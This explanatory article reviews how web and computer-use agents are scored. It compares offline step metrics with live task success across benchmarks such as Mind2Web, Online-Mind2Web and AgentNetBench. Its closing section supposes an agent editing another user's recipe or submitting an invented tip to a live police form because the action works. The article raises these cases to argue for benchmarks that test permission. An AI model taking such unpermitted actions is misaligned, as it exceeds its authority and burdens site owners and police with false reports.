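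The model got 42.2% of the test steps right. When the researchers replaced its instruction with the correct one, its accuracy rose to 68.4%. An instruction from a different step lowered it to 5.5%. A correct instruction often contains the label of the right button, which makes the button easier to find. But the model still got 55.4% right when the instruction described the button's function without using its label, so many of its original mistakes came from choosing the wrong thing to do.

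Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, examined the failures of Operator, an early web agent from OpenAI, on live websites. In 57.7% of those failures, Operator set a filter or sorting option wrongly or not at all. It often overlooked numbers and dates in the user's request. It is easy to list a filter as a valid action but hard to choose the setting the user asked for.

Knowing when to stop is a separate ability. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it in *OPENCUA* with AgentNetBench, a set of 100 recorded desktop tasks in which the agent must end the task at the right step. Their 32-billion-parameter model, OpenCUA-32B, got 81.9% of clicks and other pointer actions right but only 55.7% of endings. OpenAI's computer-use agent scored lower on pointer actions (71.7%) but much higher on endings (80.0%).

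### How errors add up over a task

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is $p^n$. An agent would complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time with 99% accuracy per step, 60% with 95%, and 35% with 90%.

This estimate is too pessimistic for an agent that can recover. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, only 2.5% of its steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and its chance of finishing ten steps rises to 78%. If every mistake only wasted a turn, and the agent had 12 turns for the ten steps, it would finish 98% of the time. Some mistakes, such as sending a message to the wrong person, can't be undone.

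Alternative routes also differ in their number of steps. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to reopen a closed browser tab. It sometimes used a keyboard shortcut, which takes one step, and sometimes used the history menu, which takes many steps and has more chances to go wrong.

The formula also assumes that errors are random. One of Wang and colleagues' smaller models completed about 20% of tasks in a single attempt. If every attempt at every task had an independent 20% chance of success, the model would have completed about 97% of the tasks at least once in 16 attempts, but it completed 38.6%. Most of its failures were therefore on tasks that it failed every time, which a single average error rate doesn't show.

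Extra steps help only if the agent uses them well. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks in working software, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 31.2% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 43.9% with 50 and 41.5% with 100. Wang and colleagues explain that most tasks need fewer than 50 steps, and that agents often waste the rest by repeating themselves or failing to recognize their mistakes.

### Mind2Web's step scores

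Mind2Web, published in 2023, contains recordings of people completing tasks on real websites. Its tasks take an average of 7.3 steps. At each step, the model sees the recorded page and predicts the next action, which researchers score in three ways:

- Element accuracy is the share of steps on which the model chose the correct element.
- Operation F1 measures how many words the predicted operation and its text share with the recorded ones.
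- Step success requires both the element and the operation to be correct.

Suppose the recorded action on the recipe page is to type "lentil soup" into the search box, and the model types "soup" into the same box. The element is correct, and both words of the predicted operation, "type soup", match words in the recorded one, "type lentil soup". Precision is therefore 100%, recall is 67% and operation F1 is 80%. The step still fails, although the search would probably find the right recipe.

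*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports all three scores for a corrected version of Mind2Web. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.7% on element accuracy, 85.1% on operation F1 and 46.5% on step success rate. Working out whether to click or type, and what to type, was much easier than choosing the element.

After each prediction, the test moves to the next recorded page, whatever the model chose. A mistake therefore can't lead the agent to the wrong page, but the agent also can't recover from a mistake or take another route.

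### From recordings to live sites

In early 2024, the SeeAct project tried Mind2Web tasks on live websites and had people judge the results. Its paper, *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, reported that GPT-4V completed 51.1% of the live tasks when a person carried out its written plans. Scores based on matching the recordings had suggested a much weaker agent, partly because other workable plans received no credit.

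WebCanvas, also from 2024, checked live runs at "key nodes", such as an address or element that the agent had to reach, but let the agent take any route between them. Its best agent reached 48.8% of the key nodes but completed only 23.1% of the tasks, so scoring partial progress would have made it look about twice as successful. Xue and colleagues point out that key nodes depend on good annotation and can stop working when a site changes.

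Recordings also go out of date. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 Mind2Web tasks, 47% had become impossible or had an outdated recorded solution. They built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. People judged six agents:

| Agent | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 |
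| Agent-E | 28.0 |

Live tests can also mislead if the tasks are too easy. Reported success rates for several agents were near 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier live benchmark. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple program that ran one Google search and opened one result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of Online-Mind2Web tasks.

Longer tasks were much harder. Average success across the six agents fell by 31.6 points from tasks that take a person up to five steps to those that take six to ten, and by another 15.4 points for tasks that take more than ten.

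Online-Mind2Web is still in use. OSU NLP Group runs it and keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic judging. The group asks developers to start every task on the specified site, because an agent that begins with a Google search may find an easier site. The table above is from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well the best agents of late 2026 perform.

Yang and colleagues published newer results for smaller models in February 2026. Their best model completed 28.0% of the tasks, averaged over two automatic judges. For some agents, the two judges' scores differed widely. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, scored 11.0% with one judge and 27.7% with the other. A live score can therefore be uncertain even when it is clear what the agent did.

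These results allow a rough check of the compounding formula. Yang and colleagues' best model had a step success rate of 50.5% on recorded Mind2Web pages. At that rate, the formula predicts it would complete at most 1.7% of six-step tasks. On live tasks that take a person six to ten steps, it completed 17.5% according to one judge and 37.8% according to the other. The tasks in the two tests differ, but a gap this large suggests many steps scored as failures were harmless. The agent may have taken another workable route or recovered from its mistake.

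### When a better step score means a worse agent

Yang and colleagues give a small example in which underestimating agents by different amounts reverses their order. An agent chooses once among three actions. The recorded action and an alternative both work, and the third makes the task fail. The example compares two policies, each a set of probabilities for choosing among the actions.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
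|---|---|---|
| Probability of the recorded action | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the valid alternative | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the bad action | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Offline score | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| True success | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The offline score doubles from A to B because it counts only the recorded action, while true success, which counts both working actions, falls from 0.9 to 0.5. On the recipe page, the recorded action might be searching for "pancakes", the other working action might be clicking the pancakes' "Edit" button directly, and the bad action might be editing the lentil soup.

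Crediting the alternative solves the problem in this example, because the offline scores become 0.9 and 0.5. But Yang and colleagues call an action "valid" only if it advances the user's task, which is a narrower meaning than in action generation. A WebVIA-style answer key would accept any of the "Edit" buttons, including the one for the lentil soup. If it also accepted the search, both policies would score 100%.

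Even with a complete list of valid actions, someone still has to mark which ones help with the goal, as MobiBench's annotators did for phone apps. That person would also have to distinguish between "Edit" buttons that an action generation benchmark can treat as interchangeable.

### What a complete answer key leaves unsolved

Even a perfect key for every recorded page would not fully predict task success. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound that shows why:

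$$J \ge 1-H\,C\,(1-M-\eta)$$

Here *J* is the probability of completing the task, and *H* is the maximum number of steps. *M* is the probability of choosing the recorded action, averaged over the recorded pages, and η is the average probability of choosing a useful action other than the recorded one. *C* measures how much the agent's distribution over pages differs from that of the recordings. If the agent visits some page at some step three times as often as the recordings do, *C* is at least 3.

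A complete key measures *M* and η together, so $1-M-\eta$ becomes the agent's true error rate on the recorded pages. The key does not change *H* or *C*. With a 5% error rate, ten steps and *C* equal to 1, the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 50%. This is lower than the earlier 60% because the bound does not assume that errors are independent. If *C* is 2, the guarantee falls to zero.

The bound also holds only if the recordings include every page the agent reaches. An agent that opens the lentil soup by mistake may reach a page that the person making the recording never saw. Whether it recovers depends on its next move, which an answer key for the recorded pages doesn't cover.

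Yang and colleagues also measured how well offline scores predicted online ones. They saved versions of two models during training and compared their scores on AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, with their scores on AndroidWorld, which uses working apps. The correlation was 0.76 overall, 0.89 for versions trained with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, and 0.63 for versions trained without it. This fits the theory, since a model that stays close to behavior learned from recordings should visit pages similar to the recorded ones.

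One of their experiments comes close to the two-policy example. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to act without first writing out its reasoning. Its step success on Mind2Web was 43.4%, slightly above the 42.7% of the version that reasoned, but it completed 12.2% of tasks on AndroidWorld, compared with 25.2% for the version that reasoned. Part of the difference could arise because Mind2Web uses websites and AndroidWorld uses phone apps. The model without reasoning also scored lower on recorded phone tasks, at 48.7% compared with 55.8%, but it would have been hard to predict from that gap that online success would halve.

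### Comparing different web agents

Versions of the same model tend to make similar choices, so comparing unrelated models is a harder test of an offline score. Yang and colleagues report results for 13 systems on both the recorded Mind2Web benchmark and the live Online-Mind2Web benchmark. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.57, a figure that does not appear in their paper. The table shows six of the systems. The GPT models used a separate model to locate elements.

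| System | Step success, recorded pages (%) | Task success, live sites (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-8B | 50.5 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.6 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5 | 47.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.9 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.5 | 15.8 |

GPT-4.1 ranks tenth of the 13 on recorded pages and ties for first on live sites. Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranks sixth on recorded pages and twelfth on live sites. Without the three GPT systems, the correlation rises to 0.82, so the remaining models' ranking on recorded pages matches their ranking on live sites fairly well.

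The difference may arise because the GUI-Libra models were trained on Mind2Web's training data and the GPT models were not. Training on this data can teach a model which of several workable actions the annotators usually chose, and this raises its offline score without making it a better agent.

### AgentNetBench, where several answers count

Wang and colleagues offer evidence that offline scores can work well. For AgentNetBench, people reviewed 100 tasks on Windows and macOS, removed redundant steps and added other acceptable actions at each step. A click counts as correct if it lands inside the box around an accepted target. The benchmark compares typed text by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other, so text with small differences can still count as correct.

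They found that offline step success tracked online task success when agents had at most 15 steps. For five of the models, they report both scores:

| Model | AgentNetBench steps (%) | OSWorld-Verified tasks, 15 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1 | 29.7 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2 | 24.3 |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8 | 3.0 |

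The two rankings differ only in the order of one neighboring pair, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9. Wang and colleagues attribute the OpenCUA models' higher offline scores partly to training on the same kind of data. They describe a power law, with task success proportional to a power of step success. Compounding would produce this relationship, since $p^n$ is a power of *p*. OpenCUA-32B's step success is 1.2 times that of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but its task success is almost seven times as high.

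Wang and colleagues expected the scores to agree best under a low step limit, which leaves little room to recover from mistakes. But the five models have the same online order with a limit of 100 steps, so recovery did not change their ranking.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The models fall into two clusters, three that were good at completing desktop tasks and two that were poor, and almost any reasonable test would separate them. The tasks cover desktop software as well as websites. Wang and colleagues did not score the same models with only one accepted action per step, so the good agreement may not be due to accepting additional actions.

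### Plug-in decision heads

An offline improvement can also carry over to some live tasks and not others. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Generate a Click?*, tested a way to make agents faster. An agent normally writes each action as text. The researchers added small classifiers, called plug-in decision heads, that use the model's internal state to pick the action type, the element and, where possible, the text from a list. If the heads are not confident enough, the model writes the action as usual.

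They measured step success on recorded Mind2Web pages from websites the model had not trained on, and task success on 174 tasks in WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites.

| Model | Mind2Web steps, new websites (%) | WebArena tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.9 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion parameters, with heads | 44.0 | 13.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | 44.5 | 13.6 |
| 8 billion parameters, with heads | 46.3 | 14.6 |

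Both scores improved, but the online gain was only about two tasks. It came entirely from 47 tasks that resembled those in the training data, where the smaller model's success rose from 34.8% to 41.8%. On the other 127 tasks, its success fell from 4.2% to 3.4%. The agent's better choices on unfamiliar websites did not help it complete unfamiliar tasks. The comparison is not exact, because the models received extra training on WebArena before the online test.

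On MiniWoB++, a collection of short web exercises, the heads slightly lowered task success for both models, from 53.3% to 52.5% for one and from 55.5% to 53.6% for the other.

Average step success also weights every step equally, but an agent can click correctly throughout a task and still fail because it cannot give the final answer. In one online test of a differently trained version, the heads chose every action and could not write new text or answer questions. This agent completed 3.1% of WebArena tasks, compared with 11.5% when the same model wrote its own actions.

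### WebMRE and the case for recordings

Recordings remain useful because live results are hard to reproduce. In preliminary tests for the WebMRE study, the same commercial agent's scores differed by up to 20 points between two installations of one benchmark. A saved model gets the same score on WebMRE every time, so researchers can measure the effect of a small change in training.

Its scores are a poor guide to which agent to use, though. The best of the small models that Gan and colleagues trained for WebMRE matched 43.2% of the recorded actions. Without training on the task, Claude Opus 4.8 matched 26.1%, GPT-5.5 25.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 20.4%. Gan and colleagues interpret the gap as the expected effect of task-specific training, not as evidence that the small models are more capable. The older GPT-5.4 found the right item in 89% of WebStep's live tasks, so GPT-5.5's score of 25.9% is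 unlikely to reflect how well such models use websites.

The recordings also have problems. Three AI models checked 465 labels that automatic searches had flagged as suspicious, and found that 225 named the wrong element. Gan and colleagues corrected these but did not check the suspicious labels in the training data. The researchers also made 59% of the screenshots by reopening the page's address, so these may not show what the previous action changed, such as a menu it opened.

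### Valid but not permitted

An action can be valid, bring the goal closer and still be one that the agent should not take. Suppose the pancake recipe belongs to another user, and the site lets anyone edit it. Clicking "Edit" works, and saving the new number completes the task. Whether the agent is allowed to make this change depends on the site's rules and what the owner has agreed to, and the page state may show neither.

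Permission also matters when an agent has no specific task. Suppose an agent is checking whether a police website works and finds a form for crime tips. It could submit an invented tip, but the police would then have to deal with a false report.

A form like this would look ordinary in an action generation test. A good answer in WebVIA's format would be to enter plausible text in the box and then click "Submit", because the model is prompted to check whether the controls work. This is harmless on a synthetic page, where nobody receives the message, but on a live police site someone may have to investigate it. The screenshot and DOM tree could be identical in both cases, so the page state alone isn't always enough to determine whether the action is acceptable.

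A test of task completion can miss the problem too. Online-Mind2Web's automatic judge checks for evidence that the agent met the task's requirements, so it might count a run as a success even if the agent also submitted a form it should have left alone.

To test permission, a benchmark would have to give the model not only a page and a goal but also who it is acting for, what that person has allowed and whether the site is real. The answer key would also have to accept asking the user or stopping as correct, even when a working button would finish the task.
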